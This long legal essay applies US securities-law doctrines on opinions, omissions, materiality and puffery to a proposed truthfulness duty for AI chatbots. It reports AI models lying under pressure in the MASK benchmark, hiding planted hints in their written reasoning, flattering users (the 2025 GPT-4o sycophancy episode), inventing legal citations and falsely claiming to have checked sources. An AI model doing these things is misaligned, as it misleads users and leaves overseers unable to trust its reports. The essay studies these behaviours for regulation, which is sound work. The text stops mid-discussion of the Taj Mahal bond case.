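Omnicare was the largest US provider of pharmacy services to nursing-home residents. When it offered shares to the public, its registration statement included two sentences about its legal compliance. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court summarized them as "we believe we are obeying the law". Both had caveats, including that several states had taken action against drug manufacturers for paying pharmacies. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares sued the company under Section 11.

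The funds chose not to allege fraud, since Section 11 doesn't require it. They argued that Omnicare's belief was wrong and that the company had left out facts investors needed. The trial court dismissed the case because the funds hadn't claimed that any officer knew the company was breaking the law. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed, holding that a speaker could be liable for an objectively false opinion even if they believed it. Omnicare's law firm, Winston & Strawn, pointed out in *Unanimous Win for Winston Client Omnicare in Blockbuster Securities Act Case* (2015) that this conflicted with other appeals courts, including the Second Circuit. Eisenkraft (2015), a lawyer for investors, also mentions the Third and Ninth.

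All nine justices agreed that the Sixth Circuit was wrong. Justice Kagan, writing for seven of them, started from the wording of Section 11, which covers an untrue statement "of fact". Adding "I think" to "The coffee is hot" removes the certainty. In Kagan's main example, a chief executive announces, "The TVs we manufacture have the highest resolution available on the market." If a competitor brought out a sharper television last month, the statement is false, even if the executive hasn't heard about it. If the executive begins with "I believe", and does believe it, the statement is still true, because she has reported only her view.

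An opinion can still create liability in three ways:

- the speaker didn't hold it;
- it contains a false fact;
- it leaves out facts about its basis, and a reasonable reader would have assumed something different.

Omnicare accepted only the first two grounds for liability. It argued that a sincere opinion can mislead people only about the speaker's state of mind. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because phrases like "we believe" are "magic words" that "can preface nearly any conclusion". Under Omnicare's rule, a company could have put "we believe" before a misleading sentence and escaped liability unless investors proved that the company was insincere, which is hard to do. Omnicare warned that companies would otherwise keep useful opinions to themselves. Justice Kagan doubted this because companies want investors to buy their securities, and a cautious company can always explain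 the basis for its opinion or make clear how tentative it is.

### A false fact behind "I think"

Embedded facts are the easiest of the three to carry over to language models. In Kagan's example, the chief executive adds that her televisions are the sharpest because they use a patented technology that competitors lack. If there is no such technology, she has made a false statement of fact, whatever she believes about the picture. A chatbot might answer, "I think you should sue, because your landlord missed the 14-day deadline." Whether to sue is a matter of judgement, but the length of the deadline is a fact that anyone can look up, and it is 21 days.

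"I think it's 30 days" is harder to classify, and a drafter shouldn't fully follow *Omnicare* on it. The Court treated "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution" as an opinion, even though a television's resolution is as easy to check as a legal deadline. On that reasoning, the wrong deadline is also an opinion, and the tenant would have to show that the chatbot misled her about the basis for its answer. A deployer could then turn every answer into an opinion by adding one line to the model's instructions telling it to say "I think".

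The rule works better for registration statements because lawyers review each sentence and "we believe" usually marks a real judgement. Justice Scalia wrote separately that no company would put "we believe" before the amount of cash it has on hand, since its managers can find out. The majority similarly noted that "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a more careful count than "I believe we have enough supply".

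A simpler test for a model's answer is to delete "I think" and look at what remains. If an authoritative source would settle it, the answer is a statement of fact. A drafter can still give credit for "I think" in the rules on hedges and penalties while treating a claim about a deadline as a statement of fact.

### What an answer implies about its basis

An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will assume that the company checked whether this is true. According to the Supreme Court, the sentence may mislead her even if the directors sincerely believe it, if the company never consulted a lawyer, if its lawyers advised the opposite, or if it knew that the federal government disagreed.

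The Court also set limits. A company doesn't have to disclose one junior lawyer's doubts about a practice that six senior lawyers approved, even if the junior lawyer turns out to be right. Readers expect an opinion in a formal filing to have more support than an offhand remark, and they take nearby hedges and disclaimers into account. Investors must also identify particular facts about what the company did or knew. In Omnicare, the funds pointed to a lawyer's warning that one contract carried a "heightened risk" under the anti-kickback laws. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether omitting the warning had made the opinion misleading.

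The principle is older than securities law. The Court cited an English case from 1884, *Smith v Land and House Property Corp*, in which the seller of a hotel described its tenant as "most desirable" when the tenant was behind with the rent. Lord Justice Bowen held that when one side knows the facts better than the other and states an opinion, it implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion.

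Justice Scalia thought the majority had taken this too far. He argued that at common law an opinion implied a reasonable basis only in special cases, such as a doctor advising a patient or a jeweller valuing a diamond. Even then, the listener was relying on the expert's judgement of how much investigation was enough. He predicted that whenever an opinion proved mistaken, investors would claim that the research behind it was inadequate. Justice Thomas objected only that the Court should have left the question of omissions to the lower courts, which hadn't yet considered it.

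Lower courts have since extended *Omnicare* beyond Section 11, and the Ninth Circuit applied it to fraud claims under Rule 10b-5 in *City of Dearborn Heights v. Align Technology* (2017). They have also enforced its limits. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), the Second Circuit dismissed a claim against a company that had expressed optimism about a drug's approval without disclosing that regulators had criticised the design of the drug's trials. It reasoned that sophisticated investors expect a company and its regulator to discuss such issues. But it let part of a claim proceed in *Abramson v. NewLink Genetics* (2020), where an executive had described what "all the major studies" of pancreatic cancer survival showed, and investors alleged that he had left out credible studies with better results.

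The *Abramson* claim resembles a common problem with chatbots, which often summarise "the research" without indicating how much of it they have consulted. Chatbot users are usually less sophisticated than Sanofi's investors, so a court should be slower to assume that they know how an answer is produced.

The majority's test suits a model better than Scalia's. His depends on how much investigation the speaker considered adequate, and it is hard to know what that would mean for a model. The majority compares what a reader would assume with what happened, and a deployer's logs can often show what happened, such as whether a chatbot that wrote "I checked the county's website" opened that site. But Scalia's distinction between experts and everyone else is still useful, because a product sold as a tax adviser implies more checking than a general chatbot asked a tax question.

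An invented citation falsely implies that a document exists and that the system relied on it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. When one of the lawyers asked whether a case was real, ChatGPT replied that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. Either answer would have been just as misleading with "I believe" in front of it.

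A model's written reasoning can omit what produced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) examined cases where a hint planted in a test question changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Such an omission misleads the reader about the basis for the answer, but the researchers could detect it only because they had planted the hints. A court would rarely have such clear evidence. A drafter should therefore cover statements about actions that leave a record, such as searching, opening a document or running a calculation, and leave out descriptions of reasoning for now.

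### Half-truths and silence

A rule about omissions needs a limit, since no answer includes everything. The U.S. Supreme Court set one for Rule 10b-5 in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a company that stored fuel oil, including a high-sulphur kind. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would effectively bar most ships from burning high-sulphur oil starting in 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its share price fell by about 41%.

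An investor sued, arguing that a separate regulation required Macquarie to disclose such trends. The Supreme Court held unanimously that breaking a disclosure rule isn't enough for a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b). The investor must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing about it is a pure omission, but telling his parents that he "had dessert" is a half-truth. Section 11, by contrast, also covers a company that leaves out a fact the rules require it to state. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Clarifies that Pure Omissions Under Item 303 of Reg. S-K* notes that the Court left open how to decide when a statement is misleading as a half-truth.

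A truthfulness obligation should draw the same line and treat an incomplete answer as a breach only if the missing part makes the rest misleading. A chatbot that correctly tells a voter when the polls close hasn't misled him by failing to mention early voting. But if he asks how to register and it answers "online, until October 20", that is a half-truth if he doesn't have the state driving licence that online registration requires. This rule helps to judge the incomplete answers that ISD found in its tests of voting questions.

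Omissions matter more in a conversation than in a filing because the user's question determines what an omission implies. Suppose someone asks which dishes on a menu contain nuts, and the chatbot lists only three of the four that do. Every item on the list is correct, but the user will conclude that the fourth dish is safe. Whether an answer meets the obligation should therefore depend on the question as well. If a drafter wants certain facts to appear whatever the user asks, such as the date of the system's information, the clause has to list them, as the disclosure rules behind Section 11 do.

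### Opinions that the speaker doesn't hold

Insincerity is the remaining way an opinion can create liability, and the hardest to apply to a model. *Omnicare* treats every opinion as stating one fact, that the speaker holds it. If models have no beliefs, "I believe" is either false whenever a model generates it or impossible to prove false.

A drafter should consider how often this problem matters before trying to solve it. In *Virginia Bankshares, Inc. v. Sandberg* (1991), a bank's directors urged minority shareholders to support a merger that would buy them out at $42 a share, which the directors called a "high" value. A jury found that one shareholder should have received $60 a share. She alleged that the directors hadn't believed the price was high and had backed the merger to keep their seats on the board.

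The U.S. Supreme Court held that a knowingly false opinion can be a misstatement of material fact. "High" may sound vague, but shareholders reasonably assume that facts support it, and evidence about the bank's assets could show whether they did. The shareholders still lost, because the merger didn't need their votes. The Court also held that disbelief isn't enough unless the opinion is also false or misleading about its subject. Otherwise, lawsuits could be based solely on the "impurities" of a director's "unclean heart". *Omnicare* later adopted the same limit for Section 11.

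If a truthfulness obligation includes this limit, sincerity matters much less. The shop chatbot that calls a jacket waterproof, contradicting the answers it gives to neutral questions, commits no breach if the jacket is waterproof. If the jacket leaks, the chatbot has made a false statement of fact, and its belief is irrelevant. Sincerity matters only for judgements that no reference work can settle, such as when an insurer's chatbot tells a customer that Plan A is "the best value for you". Even then, *Virginia Bankshares* would require evidence about the plans, for instance that Plan B offers the same cover for less. Whether the model "believed" its recommendation would then help to distinguish a mistake from a sales tactic.

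### Testing for a belief

MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, is the most developed test of this kind. It compares a model's answers under pressure with its neutral ones. The researchers published 1,000 of its 1,500 cases and kept the rest private to detect models tuned to the public ones. Each case concerns one checkable proposition. Scale Labs, a company that helped build the test, gives an example on its *MASK* page: whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo.

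For a yes-or-no proposition, the researchers asked the neutral question three times and added two related questions, and all the replies had to be consistent. The pressure tasks included continuing a draft that contained falsehoods and inventing statistics. A second model recorded what each reply claimed, and a program compared the claims. The researchers also labelled 150 cases by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

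In about a quarter of the cases, the test doesn't have to establish what the model believes, because the system's instructions contain the true fact and encourage the model to tell the user something else. These cases are the most useful for a lawyer because the instructions show that the correct information was available. For example, if a deployer's instructions include the fact that a product failed a safety test and the chatbot tells customers that it passed, we can call the answer dishonest without a theory of machine belief.

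Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. When the researchers ran each task ten times and counted it as a lie if the model lied at least once, GPT-4o's rate rose to 63.0% and Claude's to 42.1%. A contract that used such a test would have to fix the number of attempts, or each side would choose the number that suited it.

A more serious problem for a drafter is that the score counts evasive answers as not lying, along with cases where the model has no consistent belief. Llama 3.1 405B lied about as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it gave an honest answer less than half as often. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model that got only 23% of the facts right, had the lowest rate of lying, at 13.1%. It contradicted itself so often under neutral questioning that it had few consistent beliefs to lie about. A legal limit on lying alone would favor evasive or ignorant models,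 so it needs to be paired with a minimum rate of honest answers.

Some newer models have done much better on the private cases. Scale Labs reports that Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning did not lie in 95% of cases, compared with 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental and 53% for a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. All three came out in the spring of 2025, so the gap probably reflects differences in training more than the state of the technology. "Not lying" also includes cases where the model evaded the question or had no belief, which make up roughly 25% to 35% of each model's results. If Claude Sonnet 4 was within that range, it answered honestly in only 60% to 70% of cases.

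*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one person's replication, found a similar split among seven more recent models. Most were about as honest as the original trend predicted, or less so, but two were far more honest and also among the most accurate. This fits Ren and colleagues' cautious reading of their own results. They were confident that honesty doesn't improve merely because models get bigger, but not that it gets worse.

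Developers can also reduce lying with fairly little effort. In the original experiments, adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2 percentage points. Adjusting the model's internal activity raised the score by 6.6 points, and by 13.1 points for the larger 13B version. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses MASK to test another way of adjusting internal activity. Under a duty of effort, a company that never tried such measures would have to explain why.

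MASK has limits as legal evidence. Its tasks are designed to provoke lies, so the percentages don't measure how often a model lies to ordinary customers. It also scores only explicit falsehoods, so it misses half-truths. An investigator could reuse its method more easily than its scores. If the insurer's model recommended Plan A, the investigator could ask the same model about the same two plans without the insurer's instructions and see whether the answer changes.

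### Lie detectors and confessions

Other researchers look for signs of lying inside the model using a probe, a small program trained to recognise patterns in the model's internal activity. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, trained one on Llama 3.3 70B. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. They still judged it too weak to be a robust defence.

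Later work supports their caution. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 72,000 lies and honest answers from four models and found that existing detectors consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially those that a reader couldn't identify from the conversation alone, which are the lies a court would most want to detect. In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of methods on models that its researchers had set up to lie. Fairly simple methods worked best, namely further training on general examples of honesty and prompts that encourage it.

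The simplest approach is to ask the model. After GPT-4o had answered questions under pressure, Ren and colleagues told it to step out of its role and asked whether its earlier answer was true. Its replies matched the researchers' own classification in 83.6% of cases. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting a violation carried no penalty. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke the rules and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases.

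A model's confession is good evidence that something went wrong, but the absence of one proves little. A model that has got a fact wrong will usually have nothing to confess, because its neutral answer is wrong too. If every confession could be used against the company in court, the company would have a reason not to train its models to confess. An obligation could instead require the deployer to pass the correction on to the user promptly, and treat failure to do so as the breach.

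### The objection that models have no beliefs

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argues that a bare language model can't have beliefs in the full sense, because it only calculates which words are likely to come next and can't compare a sentence with the world. It may assign a high probability to "Paris" after "the capital of France is", but it can't check whether that is true. If he is right, MASK measures whether a model's outputs are consistent across prompts, and calling an inconsistency a lie is only a metaphor.

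Technical methods for identifying a model's beliefs may also be unreliable. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two methods that seemed to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. Both failed on simple variations, such as the same facts phrased with "not", so they hadn't detected a stable representation of what was true. The two philosophers still regard whether models can have beliefs as an open question that better experiments could help to answer.

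Ren and colleagues reply that models do have something that functions like belief. A model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris uses that fact consistently across many questions, and a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. In their tests, larger models passed the consistency checks more often. This is decent evidence that models store and use information about the world, though it probably wouldn't persuade someone who thinks belief requires consciousness or contact with the world.

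The law doesn't have to wait for an answer, because a statute can define its own terms. This one could avoid the word "belief" by defining a system's "settled answer" as the one it gives consistently to neutral versions of a question. It could then forbid the system to give users a contrary answer that is also false or misleading. Courts already infer directors' beliefs from minutes and other outward evidence, as *Virginia Bankshares* describes. Repeated questioning is in some ways better evidence, because an investigator can rerun the same conversation with a system a hundred times with one detail changed, which is impossible with a director's meeting.

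The more practical objection is that companies could game a behavioural definition. An insurer could train its chatbot to prefer Plan A under neutral questioning too, and the contradiction would disappear. Evans and his colleagues warned about this "strategic delusion", which no test of consistency can catch. But the rules on false facts and missing bases still apply. If Plan A costs more for the same cover, recommending it is misleading even if the chatbot consistently prefers it. The risk of gaming is a good reason to use the test of sincerity last and never to let a company defend a false statement by proving that its model was sincere.

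### How to sort an answer

A drafter or investigator can take the questions in order of difficulty, and stop at the first one that reveals a breach:

1. Without "I think" or "I believe", does the answer make a checkable claim that is false?
2. Does it misdescribe what the system did, for example by mentioning a search that never took place?
3. Given the question, does it leave out something that makes the rest misleading?
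4. If it is a judgement, does it contradict the system's settled answer and also mislead the user about its subject?

In California, "I think your landlord has 30 days to return the deposit" is a false fact. The words "I think" may affect the penalty, but they don't make the claim an opinion.

Suppose a chatbot says, "I checked the county's website, and the office is open on Saturday." The office is open, but the log contains no search, so the claim to have checked is false. A user who finds the office open has lost nothing and shouldn't receive compensation. A regulator should still count the answer as a breach, because claiming to have checked will make users trust the chatbot when it is wrong.

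If a model tells a user that "the second of your two cover letters is stronger", it is giving a judgement with no checkable claim, no stated basis and no obvious omission. The statement is not a breach just because another reader might disagree. If the model reverses its view whenever the order of the letters is swapped, it has no settled answer for the statement to contradict, so the inconsistency is a product defect rather than a lie.

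**"Plan A is the best value for you."** The insurer instructed the chatbot to recommend Plan A. Without that instruction, the same model picks Plan B in 19 of 20 neutral trials, and the price list shows that B offers identical cover for $40 less a month. The answer breaches the obligation at the third question because it leaves out the cheaper plan. Separately, the trials suggest that the model would have given the customer better advice without the insurer's instruction.

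## Deciding which vague praise and promotional claims count

If a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong founding year, almost nobody will order a different dinner, but if it wrongly says a sauce contains no peanuts, a customer could die. Both answers are false statements of fact. Securities law distinguishes such statements by whether the fact is material. Courts also use materiality to explain why nobody can sue a company for calling its staff "world-class."

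### How important a fact has to be

The standard definition of materiality comes from the Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and wanted to acquire the rest. The document sent to TSC's shareholders before they voted on the deal didn't mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. A lower court held that this omission was material because a reasonable shareholder "might" consider the omitted fact important.

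The Supreme Court thought "might" was too low a standard because companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, but it doesn't have to be important enough to change the vote. TSC's shareholders already knew that National owned 34% of the company and had chosen half of its ten directors, so the chairman's identity may have added little. If the document had left out those two facts, the omission would have been material without any need for a trial.

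If every trivial omission were a breach, developers could have their models surround each answer with minor details and warnings, making it harder for users to spot the important ones.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court adopted the same test for Rule 10b-5 and explained how to apply it to events that may not happen. Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. It then accepted an offer of $46 a share from Combustion Engineering, whose representatives it had been meeting for two years. Shareholders who had sold before the merger was announced sued. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure, but the Court refused to draw a fixed line and told courts to weigh both the probability of an event and its magnitude.

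An unlikely event can be material if it would change the share price enough, while a nearly certain event with a small effect may not be. Suppose Basic's shares had been trading at $20. A 10% chance of a merger at $46 would add about $2.60 a share, or 13% of the price, and most shareholders would want to know about it before selling. A 90% chance of a contract worth ten cents a share would add only nine cents. The Court didn't require this calculation, and it warned against reducing materiality to a formula.

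When a chatbot gives a false answer, it is usually uncertain whether anyone will be harmed. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot wrongly says that two medicines are safe to take together, and one in 1,000 readers needs hospital treatment costing $30,000. The average harm is $30 a reader. If the chatbot gives the wrong closing time and one reader in five makes a wasted trip costing $10, the average harm is $2. A rule that counted only errors likely to hurt someone would include the wrong closing time but miss the more harmful answer about the medicines.

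Rose (2021) calls the reasonable investor "at best a shadowy figure", whom courts describe only in general terms. The reasonable chatbot user is a little easier to identify, because the question usually shows what the user wants to know. Someone who asks for a registration deadline presumably considers the date important. But what depends on the answer isn't always clear from the question, and people ask chatbots many things out of idle curiosity.

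Courts usually leave materiality to a jury, which is impractical for a regulator testing a thousand answers. A drafter could instead list subjects that the rule presumes to be material, such as deadlines, doses, prices and eligibility for benefits, and let the company show that a particular error didn't matter. The Supreme Court objected in *Basic* that any fixed rule would cover too much or too little, but letting the company rebut the presumption reduces this problem. The rule should also excuse trivial falsehoods. The Court held that a false statement isn't enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5 "if the misrepresented fact is otherwise insignificant".

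### Why companies can call themselves "world-class"

Courts usually leave materiality to juries. The main exception is puffery, or vague corporate optimism, and judges routinely dismiss claims over it before trial. One reason is that a word like "strong" sets no standard that a company could fail to meet, and another is that everyone uses such words. In *ECA v. JP Morgan Chase* (2009), the Second Circuit dismissed a claim over a bank's praise of its own integrity, partly because almost every investment bank describes itself that way.

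A company can lose this protection if it knows facts that contradict the praise. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), executives of the clothing chain AnnTaylor had told investors that its inventory was "in good shape" and "under control". Investors alleged that the executives knew old, unfashionable stock was piling up, and the Second Circuit allowed the claim to proceed. "Good shape" is vague, but any ordinary meaning of it excludes stock that the company knows it can't sell at a normal price.

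The dispute over Goldman Sachs concerned even vaguer statements. The Second Circuit's *Ark. Tchr. Ret. Sys. v. Goldman Sachs Grp., Inc* (2023) quotes several, including "Our clients' interests always come first" and "Integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business." The bank also told investors that it had "extensive procedures and controls" for conflicts of interest. In April 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission accused it of selling a mortgage investment without telling buyers that a hedge fund had helped choose the contents and was betting against them. Goldman's shares fell 12.79% the next day, and fell again when the press reported further investigations. Goldman paid $550 million to settle the Commission's case. Pension funds sued separately, arguing that the bank's statements had kept its share price artificially high and cost investors more than $13 billion.

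The trial judge refused to dismiss the statements about clients and conflicts as obviously unimportant. The parties then argued over whether investors could sue as a class, which depended on whether the statements had affected the share price. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that judges should consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether it affected the price. When specific bad news makes the price fall, that news is less likely to have corrected an earlier statement if the statement was very general.

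Applying this ruling in 2023, the Second Circuit compared two hypothetical carmakers. One announces that its best-selling car passed every safety test. The other says that it strives to make its cars roadworthy and has an elaborate testing protocol, but that the task is difficult. News of failed crash tests would directly contradict the first announcement, but it wouldn't show that the second company had no protocol or didn't try. The court found a similar mismatch between Goldman's statements and the news about its conflicts, and ended the class action. The investors then agreed to drop the case, according to Faruqi & Faruqi's *Second Circuit decertifies class in Goldman ending 13 year saga* (2024), so no jury decided whether the statements were material.

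Chatbot answers have no share price, so most of this doctrine is irrelevant to them. The comparison with the carmakers is still useful because a drafter can ask whether evidence of an error makes the company's claim false. One wrong dose disproves a company's claim that its model never gives a wrong dose, but not its claim that it tests the model extensively.

### Whether people really ignore puffery

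The puffery rule assumes that investors don't rely on vague praise, and the evidence for that assumption is weak. The assumption matters in many cases. *Puffery on the Market* (Osovsky, 2017) analysed 233 federal decisions on the puffery defence from 2009 to 2013 alone.

In *Is Puffery Material to Investors* (2007), Padfield surveyed investors about the kind of statements that judges dismiss as puffery, and a substantial share considered them important. This suggests that judges dismiss too many cases, although asking people whether a statement matters also makes them pay more attention to it. In *The Best Puffery Article Ever* (2006), David Hoffman reviewed court decisions and marketing research, found that vague praise often persuades buyers, and argued that the law shouldn't assume the opposite.

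Share prices provide some evidence that investors don't ignore companies' claims to be virtuous, as the puffery doctrine assumes they do. IR Impact's *IR papers* (2023) describes research that compared the annual letters of large US companies with the market's reaction when those companies behaved unethically. The reaction was up to four times more negative for companies that had claimed to be virtuous. Investors may have believed the claims, or they may just dislike hypocrisy.

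The effect also depends on the setting. IR Impact's *How to brag* (2017) reports an experiment in which a chief executive's boast made accounting students more willing to invest when it came in a conference call and less willing when it came in a tweet. A drafter therefore shouldn't list certain words as always harmless.

Bao, Dukes and Xiao, in *Puffery as Occlusion*, offer a theory of how praise can influence even people who know it is empty. They treat such praise as pure noise in the seller's message, and conclude that it affects a purchase only if the buyer has limited attention and already leans towards the product. Presumably the noise makes reasons against buying harder to find, so the buyer follows their original preference. Both conditions often hold when someone asks a chatbot about their own business plan, because they usually like the plan already and may not have the time or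 knowledge to check the reply carefully.

### When the model flatters the user

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users and praise them. The best-known case began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of extravagant praise. In one, the model called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius" and suggested investing $30,000 in it. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on April 28.

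OpenAI attributed the change partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with users, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release was specifically for sycophancy. Sycophancy tests are now well known, so a company under a duty of effort would struggle to justify leaving them out.

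Flattery also affects what people decide. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the model more. The experiments concerned personal conflicts, so they don't prove that praise for a business plan leads people to invest. But they are good evidence against assuming that users discount a chatbot's praise as they would a salesman's.

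The usual reasons for excusing puffery mostly don't apply to a chatbot's assessments. A buyer knows that a car dealer wants to sell the car and will praise every car on the lot. A user who asks a chatbot to assess a plan has asked for an independent judgement, and the reply is about that particular plan. "Great question!" is still puffery, because nobody makes a decision based on it.

Some praise is false given the facts the user has already supplied. Suppose a user uploads a plan for a café that expects 40 customers a day, spending $6 each, on 26 days a month. That is $6,240 in monthly revenue, but the plan lists $9,000 a month for rent and wages. The chatbot replies, "Your plan is excellent and ready for investors." As with AnnTaylor's inventory, the praise is vague but contradicted by known facts, in this case the user's own figures. If the user had asked only for help with spelling, the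 case would be weaker, because a compliment made while correcting a typo isn't obviously an assessment of the finances.

Most flattery is harder to disprove. A plan can be mediocre without containing a fatal mistake, and a court shouldn't have to decide whether it deserved "excellent" or merely "good". Flattery is easier to measure over many answers. A tester can submit the same 200 plans twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and ask for a score out of ten. If the plans average 8.5 when presented as the user's own and 6 when presented as a stranger's, the model is adjusting its assessment to please the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., Anthropic, 2023) used a similar method and found that models gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to have written it or to like it.

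A contract could cap the difference between the two averages. This would allow a product meant to be encouraging, such as a writing tutor for children, as long as it encourages everyone equally. A single exaggerated compliment would be a breach only if it also contradicted a material fact.

### When the company praises the model

Companies' claims about their models are easier to regulate than praise the models write, because a person chose the words and usually had time to check them. An Ohio federal court considered such claims in *In re Upstart Holdings* (2023). Upstart, an online lender, had told investors that its AI model for assessing borrowers had a significant advantage over traditional credit scores and could respond quickly to changes in the economy. Investors alleged that the model didn't respond quickly when interest rates rose. The court dismissed some vaguer praise as puffery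 but let the claims about advantage and responsiveness proceed. Neither claim included a number, but loan records can show how well the model predicted defaults compared with credit scores, and how quickly it adjusted.

A stated error rate is even more definite. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a system that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure and similar ones were probably inaccurate and could have misled hospitals about the product's safety. The two sides announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but for five years it must explain what its accuracy measures mean and how it calculates them, or have an independent auditor support them. It must also warn customers about known harmful uses of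 its products.

To be 95% confident that its model makes fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The definition of "severe" matters as much as the size of the test, since a narrow enough definition can make almost any system look safe. A drafter should therefore require any published error rate to come with the definition of an error, the number and type of cases tested, and the version of the model.

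The US Federal Trade Commission pursued a similar claim in 2025 against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The Commission alleged that independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, barely better than a coin toss, and that Workado had trained the underlying model mainly on academic writing. The Commission's order prohibits the company from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. An accuracy figure that is roughly right for one kind of text can thus badly mislead a customer who uses the tool on another.

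Absolute claims are the easiest to disprove, because one counterexample is enough. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" when Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with about 200 questions in 2024. Their report, *Hallucination-Free?*, counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about a third.

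LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" advertisement is at best a half-truth, because a lawyer who reads it will probably expect the linked case to support the sentence next to it. LexisNexis could reply that its promise covered only the links, each of which led to a real document, and that may be literally correct.

The companies have since updated these products, so the 2024 figures no longer describe them. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI put about 200 legal research questions to three specialist tools and ChatGPT. Each scored roughly 80% for accuracy, compared with about 71% for the lawyers who took the same test. A company could fairly have advertised that its tool was more accurate than those lawyers, but not that it was free of errors.

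Punishing false numbers while excusing vague praise may lead companies to stop publishing numbers. A vendor that replaced "98% accurate" with "industry-leading accuracy" would give customers less information and face less liability. The best solution is to require vendors to publish some figures, such as their results on an agreed test.

Courts may also look harder at vague claims that a company repeats. Todd (2026), writing about companies' environmental and social claims, would let judges dismiss hyperbole as puffery but warns that repeated general statements may need to go to a jury. A vendor that puts "industry-leading accuracy" on every page of its website presumably wants customers to believe it. If the compulsory test ranks its model fifth out of six, the vendor knows of a result that contradicts the slogan, and a drafter should treat continued use of the slogan as a false statement.

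## Deciding when a hedge or a warning protects

Public companies usually publish a warning beside a sales forecast, and if sales fall short, the warning may defeat a lawsuit. US securities law has fairly detailed rules about which warnings have this effect. Most chatbots also display a permanent notice that the model can make mistakes, and some answers express doubt about a particular point. A truthfulness obligation must specify whether either kind of warning protects the company when an answer is false.

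### How a warning can make a forecast immaterial

For decades the SEC kept forecasts out of company filings, partly from a fear that unsophisticated investors would rely on them too heavily (Brinker, *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"*). The SEC changed course after finding that most investment decisions depended on estimates of future earnings. Its Rule 175, adopted in 1979, protected a forecast in a filing if the company made it in good faith and with a reasonable basis. The rule did little for companies because a judge had to look into the speaker's good faith before applying it, so it rarely ended a weak lawsuit early (Horwich 2010, *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*).

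Meanwhile, courts developed a defence of their own, which lawyers call "bespeaks caution". A well-known example involved the Taj Mahal, a casino in Atlantic City. In November 1988, Donald Trump's companies sold $675 million of bonds to buy and finish it. The bonds paid 14% interest when good corporate bonds paid 9%. In the prospectus, the partnership behind the casino said it believed that the income "will be sufficient to cover all of its debt service". Bondholders sued after learning that Trump's side planned to file for bankruptcy.

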